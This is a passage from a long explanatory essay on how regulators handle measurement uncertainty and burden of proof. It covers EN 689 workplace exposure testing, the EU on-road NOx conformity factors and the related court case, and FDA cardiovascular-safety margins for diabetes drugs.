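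For example, suppose nine results have a geometric mean of 20% of the limit and a geometric standard deviation of 2.5. U is 1.76, so the group fails. The best estimate of the 95th percentile is 90% of the limit, but the upper bound is 129%. To pass, the employer would have to reduce the geometric mean to about 15% of the limit or make the exposures less variable.

If those estimates are right, an OSHA inspector with an SAE of 0.13 would cite this workplace on about 3% of visits. Under EN 689, the employer has not shown that the same workplace complies. Both results are correct because the inspector has to prove that one shift was over the limit, while the employer has to show that nearly all shifts are under it.

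EN 689 has an undecided zone only in the preliminary test. A group that doesn't show compliance in the statistical test fails, and BOHS calls for prompt action, such as better ventilation or different working methods. A group that passes still needs rechecking, after two years if its geometric mean is below 10% of the limit and after three months if it is above half the limit. BOHS expects inspectors to care less about a stray high reading than about whether the controls work and are maintained.

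BOHS adds a test for individuals, because a group can pass even when one member is regularly exposed to more than the rest. If differences between workers account for at least a fifth of the total variance, the employer must also show there is less than a 20% chance that any individual has more than 5% of shifts over the limit.

### How often the tests misclassify a workplace

*Is the New EN689 a Better Standard to Test Compliance* (D'Errico, Houba and Kromhout, 2021) applied the current standard and its 1995 predecessor to 1,383 dust measurements from 210 groups of workers in the European minerals industry, assuming a limit of 1 mg/m³. The current standard's preliminary test left 61% of the groups undecided after three measurements and 45% after five.

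The old version of the statistical test failed 17% of groups, and the current version failed 29%. In the form used for this comparison, the old version required only a best estimate that no more than 5% of exposures were over the limit. The current version also requires 70% confidence that this is true, which moved 24 groups from a pass to a fail. The groups' true exposures are unknown, so the comparison shows how often the tests disagree but not how often either is wrong.

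Clerc and Vincent (2014), in *Assessment of occupational exposure to chemicals by air sampling*, came closer to measuring errors. They collected between 120 and 290 toluene measurements for each of five groups at a printing plant, enough to treat the decision based on the full set as correct. They then simulated 1,000 surveys for each of several sample sizes, from two to twelve measurements. With more measurements, decisions improved under the French rule, which uses the same 70% criterion as EN 689, but got worse under a test from the old European standard that allowed only 0.1% of exposures over the limit. A test that gets worse with more data is clearly a poor one, although the study covered only one solvent at one plant.

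The error rates of the 70% test can also be calculated if exposures are lognormal. The table gives the chance that a group passes with nine measurements, at 70% confidence and at 95%. It leaves out the separate rule that a group fails if any reading is over the limit.

| Shifts truly over the limit | Passes at 70% confidence | Passes at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 59% |
| 1% | 73% | 23% |
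| 5% | 30% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 2% |
| 20% | 3% | under 1% |

At 70% confidence, a group with 1% of its shifts over the limit fails about a quarter of the time, even though the criterion allows 5%. A group with 10% of its shifts over the limit passes about one time in eight. These error rates are high compared with those for a breath test or a laboratory's cannabis result, almost entirely because only nine shifts are used to judge a whole year.

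The preliminary test is more reliable in workplaces where exposure varies moderately between shifts than in those where it varies widely. If 5% of shifts are over the limit and the geometric standard deviation is 2.5, the chance that three results all fall below 10% of the limit is under 1%. If the geometric standard deviation is 4, the chance is 12%, because exposure is then very low on most shifts and extreme on the bad ones. An employer with only three results can't tell which kind of workplace it has.

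### The choice between 70% and 95% confidence

According to Hewett, NIOSH held in 1977 that an employer should in principle be 95% confident that 95% of each worker's exposures are below the limit. In 2011 OSHA similarly called sampling that showed compliance with 95% certainty "compelling evidence". The French regulations of 2009 set the confidence level at 70%, and BOHS and EN 689 followed.

The main argument for 70% confidence is that sampling is expensive. BOHS says that this level makes the test workable with a modest number of samples and balances the risk of failing good workplaces against the risk of passing bad ones. The table supports this. At 95% confidence with nine measurements, more than three quarters of groups with only 1% of shifts over the limit would fail. To pass as often as they do at 70%, these groups would need about 36 measurements, each of which requires equipping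 a worker for a full shift.

The choice of confidence level can also decide a case with plenty of data. For the cotton mill, BOHS supposes a limit of 1.7 mg/m³. With all 26 measurements, the upper bound on the 95th percentile is about 1.5 mg/m³ at 70% confidence and 1.98 mg/m³ at 95%, so the mill would pass the statistical test at 70% confidence and fail it at 95%.

The argument against requiring only 70% confidence is that workers bear more of the risk when measurements are uncertain. A group exactly at the 5% criterion passes three times in ten, compared with one time in 20 at 95% confidence. The 70% rule implies that a missed breach is only a little over twice as bad as a wrongful finding, whereas the 95% rule implies that it is 19 times as bad. The lower ratio seems reasonable for an irritant that makes eyes water, especially as the employer will measure again, but it is harder to defend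 for a substance that causes cancer or permanent lung damage. BOHS recommends extra care with such substances when deciding how soon to measure again, but its test still requires 70% confidence.

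## Measurement margins in on-road vehicle emissions tests

In its on-road emissions tests, the European Union lets a car's measured result exceed the legal limit by a margin fixed in advance, to allow for measurement uncertainty. By the logic of ISO 14253-1, that uncertainty should count against the car maker, because the maker, like an employer under EN 689, has to show compliance before anyone accuses it of a breach. The EU rules also include a procedure for reducing the margin, which has fallen from 50% of the limit to 10% for nitrogen oxides.

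### Why the tests moved onto the road

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that harm the lungs, and much of the NOx in cities comes from diesel engines. Under the Euro 6 standard, a diesel car may emit at most 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. For years authorities checked compliance only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Makers tuned their engines to that sequence, and many diesel cars that passed the test emitted several times the limit on the road. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting software that recognised the laboratory test and cut emissions only during it.

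The laboratory instruments measured the exhaust reasonably well. The main problem was that cars behaved differently on the rollers than in traffic. This difference nearly always favoured the manufacturer, so fixing it required a different test rather than a guard band.

The European Commission had been working on an on-road emissions test since January 2011, according to its *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), which added on-road tests to the laboratory ones. The on-road tests measure *real driving emissions*, meaning a vehicle's emissions "under its normal conditions of use". The tester fits the car with a *portable emissions measurement system* (PEMS), a set of gas analysers connected to the exhaust pipe, with a flow meter and a satellite receiver. The system repeatedly multiplies the concentration of nitrogen oxides (NOx) by the exhaust flow to calculate the mass of NOx emitted.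 Dividing the total mass by the distance driven gives a result in mg/km.

Measuring emissions on the road is harder than in a laboratory. The flow meter has its own error, and the analysers are subject to *zero drift*, where their reading for clean gas moves away from zero during the trip. The exhaust of a diesel car emitting 80 mg/km of NOx contains very roughly 40 parts per million of NOx on average, so a reading that was off by 5 parts per million throughout a trip would change the result by about 10 mg/km.

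### How the conformity factor works

The EU allowed for these errors with a *conformity factor*. The highest permitted result is the Euro 6 limit multiplied by this factor, according to *EU*, DieselNet's reference page on the tests. The table shows the diesel limit of 80 mg/km multiplied by each factor.

| Factor | Mandatory for new types | Mandatory for all new cars | Highest result that passes (mg/km) |
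|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | September 2017 | September 2019 | 168 |
| 1.5 | planned for January 2020 | planned for January 2021 | 120 |
| 1.43 | January 2020 | January 2021 | 114.4 |
| 1.10 | September 2023 | September 2024 | 88 |

The factor of 1.5 consisted of 1 for the limit itself and 0.5 for the extra uncertainty of portable equipment. The remaining 0.6 in the temporary factor of 2.1 gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars and was unrelated to measurement. In 2017, a car could therefore exceed the limit by 88 mg/km, of which 40 was for measurement uncertainty and 48 was for the transition.

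By the Commission's own estimate of the uncertainty, a result between 120 and 168 showed that a car was over the limit, but the car still passed. There may have been good reason to give carmakers time, since they couldn't redesign every diesel engine in a year. But using a single factor for both purposes made the delay in enforcement look like an allowance for instrument error. British speeding thresholds similarly combine device error with police discretion.

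From April 2016, new models had to take the on-road test, but at first they could not fail it, according to *Real Driving Emissions* by AECC, the trade association for emission-control technology.

The 0.5 margin in the conformity factor covered only the additional uncertainty of portable equipment compared with a laboratory. *Error analysis* (2015), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the expected laboratory error at up to 25%, or 15 mg/km, for a car emitting 60 mg/km. The conformity factor included no separate allowance for that error.

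### How the margin fell

The rules called for an annual review of the margin and for revisions as the equipment or the procedure improved. The Joint Research Centre carried out the reviews. Its first, *Real driving emissions* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018), assessed the equipment as it stood in 2017. Experimental data from members of the Commission's working group gave a margin between 0.24 and 0.43, depending on how the analysers' zero was assumed to drift during a trip. In May 2018 the EU lowered the margin from 0.5 to 0.43, the value in that range most favourable to manufacturers. The planned factor of 1.5 became 1.43 before it was mandatory.

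The Joint Research Centre then measured the drift instead of assuming it. In 2018 and 2019 it tested analysers under real operating conditions, as its *Real Driving Emissions* describes. The instruments came from four manufacturers and probably covered the whole European market, according to DieselNet's *JRC publishes assessment report on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2020). The review suggested a margin of 0.32, which gave about 9 mg/km less leeway than the earlier, cautious assumption.

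A third review, which drew on more than 550 tests, lowered the margin to 0.23, according to the Commission announcement reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. Part of the fall came from better equipment. DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021) reports that the uncertainty of the exhaust flow meter in urban driving fell from 10% to 7.5%. The rest came from a change in how the margin was estimated, so the decline from 0.5 to 0.23 doesn't mean the instruments became twice as accurate.

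The legal margin stayed at 0.43 until the Euro 6e rules cut it to 0.10, as ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022) shows. The new margin applied to new vehicle types from September 2023 and to all new vehicles a year later, according to the UK government's *EM on an EU regulation to introduce Euro 6e emissions requirements* (2023). For three and a half years after the 2020 review, manufacturers could therefore get new types approved with a margin that the Commission's own scientists thought too large.

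The reason the margin then fell to 0.10 is less clear, since the last review had suggested 0.23. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) cites the 2020 and 2021 reviews to justify the cut and says that changes in how testers calculate the result should accompany it. It doesn't say how much each contributed.

The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that a car fails one test if 0.23 is twice the relative standard uncertainty and the errors follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the readings is then 11.5% of the true value.

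| Factor | Car truly at 80 mg/km fails | Car truly at 100 mg/km fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43, in force until Euro 6e | under 0.1% | 11% |
| 1.32, suggested in 2020 | 0.3% | 31% |
| 1.23, suggested in 2021 | 2% | 56% |
| 1.10, Euro 6e | 19% | 85% |

A car emitting a quarter more than the limit would pass about nine tests in ten under the old factor but would usually fail under the new one. Cars exactly at the limit would also fail about a fifth of their tests under the new factor. The true rate of wrongful findings is lower than that if the new method of calculation removed some of the error. If it didn't, Euro 6e gave the regulated party less benefit of the doubt and moved closer to the simple rule.

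Even so, this procedure worked better than most, and certainly better than Britain's handling of its blood-alcohol deduction. The EU stated the reason for its margin in advance, so reviewers knew what to measure and could easily spot an outdated figure. The weakness was that the old margin stayed in force until the Commission passed a new regulation. If the margin had been set to expire unless renewed, carmakers would have had more reason to want a prompt review.

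The EU chose one margin for all portable systems, as WADA did for its laboratories. It could have set a separate margin for each instrument, since SIST (2021), the Slovenian edition of the European standard EN 17507, contains a procedure for working out a suitable uncertainty margin for each one.

### A margin for the party that must prove compliance

To get approval, a manufacturer must "demonstrate that the vehicles comply" with the rules. But the 10% margin counts in the manufacturer's favour, so a diesel car's result may reach 88 mg/km. If the margin counted against the manufacturer, the result would have to be below about 73 mg/km. With the earlier margin of 43%, these figures would have been about 114 and 56 mg/km.

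One reason to accept this is that authorities also test cars already on the road, and in those tests the authorities are the ones alleging a breach. With the same margin at both stages, a car can't fail approval with a result that would be acceptable a year later. Cars must also still pass the laboratory test, so the on-road allowance doesn't excuse a car that emits more than 80 mg/km in the laboratory. But a regulator could have required a lower result at approval, when the maker chooses and prepares the car, than in later checks on cars in use.

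The margin doesn't cover differences between trips. The European Commission's draft on-road rules for Euro 6e, *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2022), require a car to stay within the limits in "any possible" valid test, over both the urban part and the whole trip. Passing a test creates only a presumption of conformity, which further tests can overturn.

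Suppose a car averages 65 mg/km, with a standard deviation of 15 mg/km between valid trips. About 6% of trips will give readings above 88. To reduce that to one trip in 1,000, the maker has to bring the average down to about 42, roughly half the legal limit. Makers who take the rule seriously therefore can't design for an average of 88. The rule gives them the benefit of the doubt about instrument error, but not about which trip the tester will drive.

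### The case brought by Paris, Brussels and Madrid

The three cities went to court in 2016, when the factors were still 2.1 and 1.5. Paris called them a "permis de polluer" (licence to pollute) because they allowed 168 and later 120 mg/km, when the legislature had set a limit of 80 (Ville de Paris, 2020). Nearly 140,000 people signed a petition by the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo.

The legal question was who could grant a margin. The European Parliament and the Council, which together make EU legislation, had set the limit of 80 in 2007 and left the test procedures to the Commission. If the conformity factor was part of the test, the Commission could choose it, but if the factor changed the limit, only the legislature could.

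In December 2018 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts involved, ruled for the cities. It said the Commission "did not have the power to amend the Euro 6 emission limits" (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities*, 2018). The judges accepted that technical reasons could justify some adjustment, but thought that factors this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard. They annulled both the temporary and the final factor.

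That reasoning is strongest for the temporary part of the margin, which let cars pass after a proven breach. It is harder to apply to the part that covers instrument error, because a strict reading of the judgment might require the legislature to approve even an honest allowance for uncertainty. But the 50% allowance was wide enough for a car emitting 110 mg/km to pass most of the time, and the people breathing the exhaust had no say in it.

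The city network C40 celebrated the judgment partly because the court had allowed cities to sue, which C40 called a "major legal precedent" in *The General Court of the European Union upholds action brought by cities* (2018). Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, as Agence Europe's *Court rules inadmissible action of three European capitals against EU law* reports, and the higher court set the judgment aside in January 2022, ending the precedent after three years.

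The Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the General Court's judgment because the three cities lacked standing. Under EU law, a city can challenge a regulation like this one only if the regulation directly concerns it. According to the Court's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), this regulation did not directly concern the cities because they remained free to restrict polluting cars locally. The Climate Litigation Database's *Ville de Paris and Others v. European Commission* notes that low-emission zones don't conflict with the EU's on-road testing rules.

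The Court of Justice did not decide whether the Commission was entitled to set the factors, or how large an instrument margin can be before it amounts to a higher limit. The General Court's answer no longer has legal force.

Euro 6e has since turned the conformity factors into error margins for the equipment, as DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments* explains. The tester now adjusts the measured result for the margin, and the final result may not exceed the limit of 80. A reading of 88 just passes under either rule, but the new wording keeps the legislature's limit at 80, which would make it harder to argue that the Commission had raised it.

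### What Euro 7 changes

The Commission proposed dropping the allowance in the next standard, Euro 7. According to a recital preserved by Parltrack, a database of EU legislative documents, the limits should be based on on-road measurements, so on-road testing "no longer requires the use of conformity factors". This was reasonable, since the legislature could have built the uncertainty into the limit, as Germany's courts did for drink-driving.

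A member of the European Parliament proposed deleting the sentence that ruled out a margin, and the Council of the European Union went back to the existing on-road tests in its compromise text. The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), calls for tests in real driving conditions with few restrictions, but its recital on those tests no longer rules out a margin. The NOx limit for diesel cars also stayed at 80 mg/km.

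Euro 7 became mandatory for new types of car on 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later, with more time for small manufacturers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) requires that the final on-road result not exceed the limit. It sets no margin of its own and refers to UN Regulation No 168 for the test. The 10% margin has probably carried over, because Euro 7 methods have to reflect those of Euro 6, and the European Commission aligned Euro 6e with the UN rules.

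A maker can also give up some of its leeway by declaring a maximum below the legal limit, and authorities then hold its cars to that figure. With a declared maximum of 60 mg/km and a 10% margin, the highest reading that passes is 66 mg/km. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* added a standard form on which every maker must declare that its vehicles comply in all valid on-road tests. The declaration makes the maker answerable for future trips but doesn't reduce the uncertainty of the measurement.

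The 2025 rules also address the problem that led to on-road testing, which is that a car could detect a test and run more cleanly than usual during it. It could recognise a portable system from a rise in pressure at the exhaust pipe, a signal from its rear parking sensors or a data recorder plugged into its diagnostic port. A margin for instrument error would not reveal such cheating, so authorities looking for it may vary the driving conditions unpredictably. They judge the results against separate technical thresholds instead of the emission limits.

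## Drug approval rules that make the applicant exclude a risk

A drug company applying for approval and a car maker in the EU's on-road tests both have to demonstrate compliance, but only the car maker gets a margin in its favour. When regulators worry about a particular harm from a drug, the company often has to pay for a trial showing that the harm is smaller than a stated amount, and any uncertainty in the trial counts against it.

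The best-known example is a rule for type 2 diabetes drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in 2008 and withdrew in 2020. Companies had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a drug's *risk ratio* was below limits set by the FDA. The risk ratio is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the new drug divided by the rate among patients on a comparison treatment, so a ratio of 1 means no added risk.

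### Rosiglitazone and the evidence before 2008

Before 2008, a company could get a diabetes drug approved mainly by showing that it lowered blood sugar. *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* (Granger and Sharma, 2020) reports that approval generally required safety data from only 300 to 600 patients treated for six months and 100 treated for a year. Trials often excluded people with heart disease, although cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes.

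The FDA approved rosiglitazone on this kind of evidence in 1999. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack by 43% and of cardiovascular death by 64% (FDA 2018). The 95% interval for the increase in heart attack risk ran from 3% to 98%, so the data only just excluded no effect and couldn't exclude a near doubling. Nissen had already found a similar problem with muraglitazar, then awaiting approval. Of the 2,374 patients taking it, 35 had died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups, a ratio of 2.23 with an interval from 1.07 to 4.66.

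The 2008 rule was a response to uncertainty about rosiglitazone more than to any proven harm. Eight years after the drug was approved, and after millions of people had taken it, nobody could say whether it caused heart attacks. The alarm may have been false. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a re-examination of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks.

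### The limits of 1.8 and 1.3

In July 2008 the FDA consulted a committee of outside experts, most of whom thought an upper bound between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable. That December, the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits, which create three possible outcomes.

| Upper end of the 95% interval | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more evidence, such as a large safety trial, before it applies |
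| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug, but the company generally has to run another trial to get below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA may approve the drug, generally without another cardiovascular trial |

The middle outcome let patients have a promising drug while the company collected the rest of the evidence. The guidance was not legally binding, but the FDA applied it to every new type 2 diabetes drug, including those with no sign of a problem.

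A drug whose true ratio is exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing, because that is the share of results that fall far enough below the true value. EU food inspectors use the same 2.5% standard to protect sellers from a wrongful finding, whereas the drug rule uses it to protect patients from a missed breach.

Because the company ran the trial, the FDA also asked for safeguards against a count biased in the drug's favour. An independent committee had to decide which events qualified, without knowing who had received the drug. The company had to submit a statistical plan and pool its mid- and late-stage trials, which made it harder for the company to repeat trials until one passed.

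The FDA also warned against relying only on the upper bound. It said an estimate of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even with an upper bound below 1.8. A trial would need more than 460 events to produce that combination. The lower end of its interval would be about 1.25, so the trial would show that the drug was harmful even though the result met the limit.

### How many events a proof takes

The 1.8 and 1.3 limits are *non-inferiority margins*, the largest amounts by which a new treatment may be worse than the comparison and still count as acceptable. The cost of proving that a drug is within the margin depends on the number of cardiovascular events in the trial, because patients who have no event add very little information about the ratio.

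Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is 0 if the drug doesn't change the risk. If the two groups are the same size, the logarithm's standard uncertainty is about 2 divided by the square root of the total number of events. To pass, a drug needs an observed logarithm at least 1.96 standard uncertainties below the logarithm of the margin.

A harmless drug won't give an observed value of exactly 0. In one trial out of ten, chance alone will put the result more than 1.28 standard uncertainties too high. If the company wants a 90% chance of passing, which statisticians call 90% *power*, the distance from 0 to the logarithm of the margin has to cover both amounts. Solving for the number of events gives:

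Events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

The table applies this formula to several margins. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

| Margin | Events needed | Patient-years if 4% have an event each year | Patient-years if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 3,050 | 12,200 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 15,275 | 61,100 |
| 1.2 | 1,264 | 31,600 | 126,400 |

Tightening the margin from 1.8 to 1.3 requires five times as much data. The last two columns show why companies enrolled older and sicker patients, as the FDA had recommended. In healthier people, the same proof would take four times as long or four times as many participants.

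A safe drug can also fail if its trials record too few cardiovascular events. According to the FDA's 2018 review, the development programmes for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin had recorded only 40, 38 and 18 such events when the agency reviewed them. By the same formula, a ratio of exactly 1.0 in equal groups would have given upper bounds of about 1.86, 1.89 and 2.52, all above the 1.8 limit. With 18 events, a harmless drug has only a 24% chance of passing.

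The requirement applied even to companies that had finished their trials before the rule existed. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that the FDA might not approve alogliptin because it had too little data on cardiovascular risk. Its maker, Takeda, had to start a large trial, and the FDA did not approve the drug until 2013. Nobody had shown that alogliptin was dangerous, and 18 events would have been far too few to keep it off the market under a rule that gave the regulated party the benefit of the doubt.

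### What the trials found and what they cost

By October 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance. The saxagliptin trial alone enrolled 16,492 patients and recorded 1,222 events, about 30 times as many as the original programme. None of the eight trials found a higher risk of the combined cardiovascular outcome.

Several of these trials found that the drug lowered cardiovascular risk. The pre-approval trial of semaglutide was designed to record at least 122 events, the number needed to exclude a risk ratio of 1.8. It found a ratio of 0.74, with an upper bound of 0.95. *Transitioning to active-controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy of medications* (McGuire, D'Alessio and colleagues, 2022) describes how results like these led treatment guidelines to prioritise two classes of diabetes drugs for patients at high cardiovascular risk. The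 FDA had only wanted to exclude harm, but a trial large enough to exclude a 30% increase in risk can also detect a moderate decrease.

The trials also found harms that the limits did not cover. Granger and Sharma report that saxagliptin raised the risk of heart failure (ratio 1.27, interval 1.07 to 1.51) and that canagliflozin roughly doubled the risk of amputation. For alogliptin, the heart failure ratio was 1.19 (interval 0.90 to 1.58). That interval includes 1, so it doesn't prove harm, but its upper end is above 1.3, so alogliptin would have failed if the FDA had applied its limit to heart failure. Placing the burden on the company protected patients only against the outcomes the agency had named in advance.

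Hirshberg and Katz, in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*, put the cost of these trials at hundreds of millions of dollars. They worked for AstraZeneca, which had an interest in lighter requirements, but the figure is plausible for trials that ran for years in dozens of countries. They also worried that the expense would draw money away from studying a drug's other risks. (A figure of $2 billion in Granger and Sharma's slides covers everything from a drug's discovery to its approval.)

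The requirement to run these expensive trials had some benefit, even though none of the eight drugs turned out to be harmful. A company that suspects its drug of damaging the heart has little reason to spend hundreds of millions on proving it, so the rule may have kept the worst candidates from ever completing a trial. Nobody knows how many there were. The reassuring results also helped patients who would otherwise have faced another decade of uncertainty like the one over rosiglitazone.

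### Why the FDA withdrew the rule

In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether applicants should still have to exclude an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, even without a warning sign. The committee voted 10 to 9 in favour, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Most members wanted to replace the two-step system, and many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. By the formula, that limit would require 256 events, about twice as many as the first step but less than half as many as the second. A think tank of academics, companies and regulators had recommended that year that approval depend only on the 1.3 margin, according to the NHS's *Impact of regulatory guidance on evaluating cardiovascular risk of new glucose*.

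The agency chose neither option and in March 2020 withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft notes that none of the trials had found a higher risk of heart attacks and similar events, and that the committee wanted data on a wider range of harms. It recommends that companies provide at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have kidney or cardiovascular disease.

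These numbers specify how much evidence a company must collect, but not what the evidence must show. Suppose the comparison group is as large as the group on the drug and 1% of patients have a cardiovascular event each year. The trials would then record about 80 events, and an observed risk ratio of 1.0 would have an upper confidence bound of about 1.55. This is much better evidence than before 2008, but much weaker than the old final standard required. The FDA can still ask a company to exclude a particular degree of risk if it has a specific concern, so that burden now depends on somebody noticing a warning sign.

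In making this change, regulators relied on prior knowledge. After a run of trials that found no harm, the next drug seems less likely to be harmful, so another huge trial seems less worthwhile. That argument is good for a new drug in a familiar class but weaker for one that works in a new way. Most of the 2018 committee thought that even drugs of the same class should be judged individually, because nobody knew why some of them protected the heart.

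The FDA has never finalized the replacement, as far as the public record shows. It still listed the replacement as a draft in May 2026, more than six years after withdrawing the old rule.

### Heart rhythm and generic drugs

When a company has to exclude a harm, it can benefit from patients not sticking to their assigned treatment. If patients stop taking the drug, or patients in the comparison group start taking something similar, the two groups become more alike and the ratio moves towards 1. This makes a harm easier to miss, whereas in a trial meant to prove a benefit it would count against the company.

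Suppose a drug raises risk by 30%, but patients are off the drug for 30% of the trial, and the extra risk disappears during that time. The trial then measures a ratio of about 1.21 instead of 1.3. With 611 events, the chance that the drug meets the 1.3 limit rises from 2.5% to 14%. More events would raise that chance further, because the estimate would cluster more tightly around 1.21.

Regulators make drug companies account for measurement uncertainty in tests of heart rhythm. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover between beats, which can occasionally trigger a fatal rhythm. Under guideline E14 of the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug rules between countries, a company usually gives the drug to healthy volunteers and compares their heart tracings with those taken on placebo. The result is negative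 if the upper bound of a one-sided 95% interval for the largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. An estimated effect of 6 milliseconds is negative if its standard uncertainty is 2 milliseconds, because the upper bound is 9.3, but not if the uncertainty is 3 milliseconds, because the bound is then 10.9.

The study normally includes a *positive control*, a drug known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or a little more, often the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the researchers can't detect that effect, a finding of no effect from the new drug is weak evidence. This stops a company from passing with an insensitive test. A company that fails usually has to monitor heart tracings more closely in its later trials, which is mild compared with a refusal, and many drugs that lengthen the interval still reach the market.

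Makers of generic drugs must meet both a lower and an upper limit. To show that a generic is *bioequivalent* to the original, the company measures how much of the drug enters the blood and how high the concentration peaks. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic to the original has to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. (The upper limit is 125% because that is the inverse of 80%.) A generic whose true ratio is at either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

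Because the whole interval must fit within the limits, the estimated difference between a generic and the original has to be much smaller in practice than the 20 or 25% that people sometimes think is allowed. Suppose 24 volunteers take both products at different times, and one person's absorption of the same product typically varies by 20% between occasions. The estimated ratio then has to be between about 88% and 113%. If absorption varies by 50%, the interval is too wide to fit even when the two products match exactly, so the company has to recruit more volunteers. This is the same problem as with alogliptin, but it is much cheaper to fix here because the trial lasts days and doesn't have to wait for heart attacks to occur.

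Regulators may widen the 80–125% range for highly variable drugs, if the company measures the variation properly, and they tighten it to roughly 90–111% for drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous. The burden of proof is the same in each case.

### Who sets the margin

The diabetes rule placed the burden of proof on the company, but its first limit was lenient. A drug that truly raised cardiovascular risk by 30% had a 44% chance of meeting that limit, 1.8, in a 122-event trial. If a million patients with a 4% yearly risk took such a drug, it would cause about 12,000 extra events a year until the second trial detected the risk. The FDA set the pre-approval limit well above the range its advisers preferred, presumably because a stricter one would have delayed every new drug by years.

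Even the final limit of 1.3 allowed some harm. A drug that raises risk by 10% passes a 611-event trial about 54% of the time and a 1,222-event trial about 83% of the time. The larger trial is more likely to lead to approval because the drug's true risk is within the limit. A regulator who objects to approving such a drug needs a tighter limit, since a higher confidence level would only require a larger trial.

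Regulators can use judgement to make up for a loose margin. A trial of ITCA 650, an implant that releases the diabetes drug exenatide, found a cardiovascular risk ratio of 1.21 with an upper bound of 1.63. This met the 1.8 limit, but the FDA refused approval in 2020. In 2023 an advisory committee voted 19 to 0 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, which also included kidney injury. The agency used the discretion it had reserved in 2008 to look at the whole interval. This discretion protects patients, but it leaves companies unsure what result will be enough.

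When a new drug is compared with an effective drug instead of a placebo, the company usually proposes the margin and the regulator reviews it. For example, *Weekly Insulin Efsitora Alfa (Onswik) Gains FDA approval for Type 2 Diabetes* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a weekly insulin injection had to be no more than 0.4 percentage points worse than daily insulin on HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The observed differences were close to zero, so the choice of margin hardly mattered.

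It mattered more for tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly compared with dulaglutide, its own older drug, which reduces cardiovascular risk. Lilly wanted to show, without giving anyone a placebo, that tirzepatide would have beaten one. Based on trials of drugs in dulaglutide's class, McGuire and colleagues, several of whom worked for Lilly, were 97.5% sure that dulaglutide's risk ratio against placebo was below 0.95. Since 1 divided by 0.95 is about 1.05, they reasoned that a new drug whose risk ratio against dulaglutide is below 1.05 should also be better than placebo.

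The planned 1,600 events were enough only because Lilly expected tirzepatide to be 10% better than dulaglutide. If the two drugs had been equally good, the trial would have needed about 17,600 events for a margin of 1.05, according to the formula. The trial found a ratio of 0.92 with an upper bound of 1.01, which met the margin but did not prove that tirzepatide was better than dulaglutide. In August 2026, the FDA approved tirzepatide for reducing cardiovascular risk, according to Eli Lilly's *FDA approves Lilly's Mounjaro (tirzepatide) to reduce cardiovascular risk in adults* (2026).

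A different choice of evidence would have produced a different margin. In dulaglutide's own trial, the upper bound against placebo was 0.99, which implies a margin of 1.01 and would have put tirzepatide's result right at the limit. Among the patients in that trial who already had cardiovascular disease, the group most like the patients in Lilly's trial, the upper bound was 1.02, so no margin based on that group could have guaranteed an advantage over placebo. Pooling several trials is a sensible way to get a more stable estimate, but the researchers had to choose which trials to include. They left out a trial of lixisenatide, a drug of the same class that had shown no benefit, because its patients and pharmacology were different.

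A margin can also become looser after a company has set it. In one of the main trials of ximelagatran, a blood thinner meant to replace warfarin for preventing strokes, the investigators expected about three strokes or similar clots per 100 patients a year on warfarin and allowed up to two more on ximelagatran. The actual rate on warfarin was only 1.2, so the margin, which ximelagatran met easily, would have allowed more than two and a half times as many strokes and clots as on warfarin.

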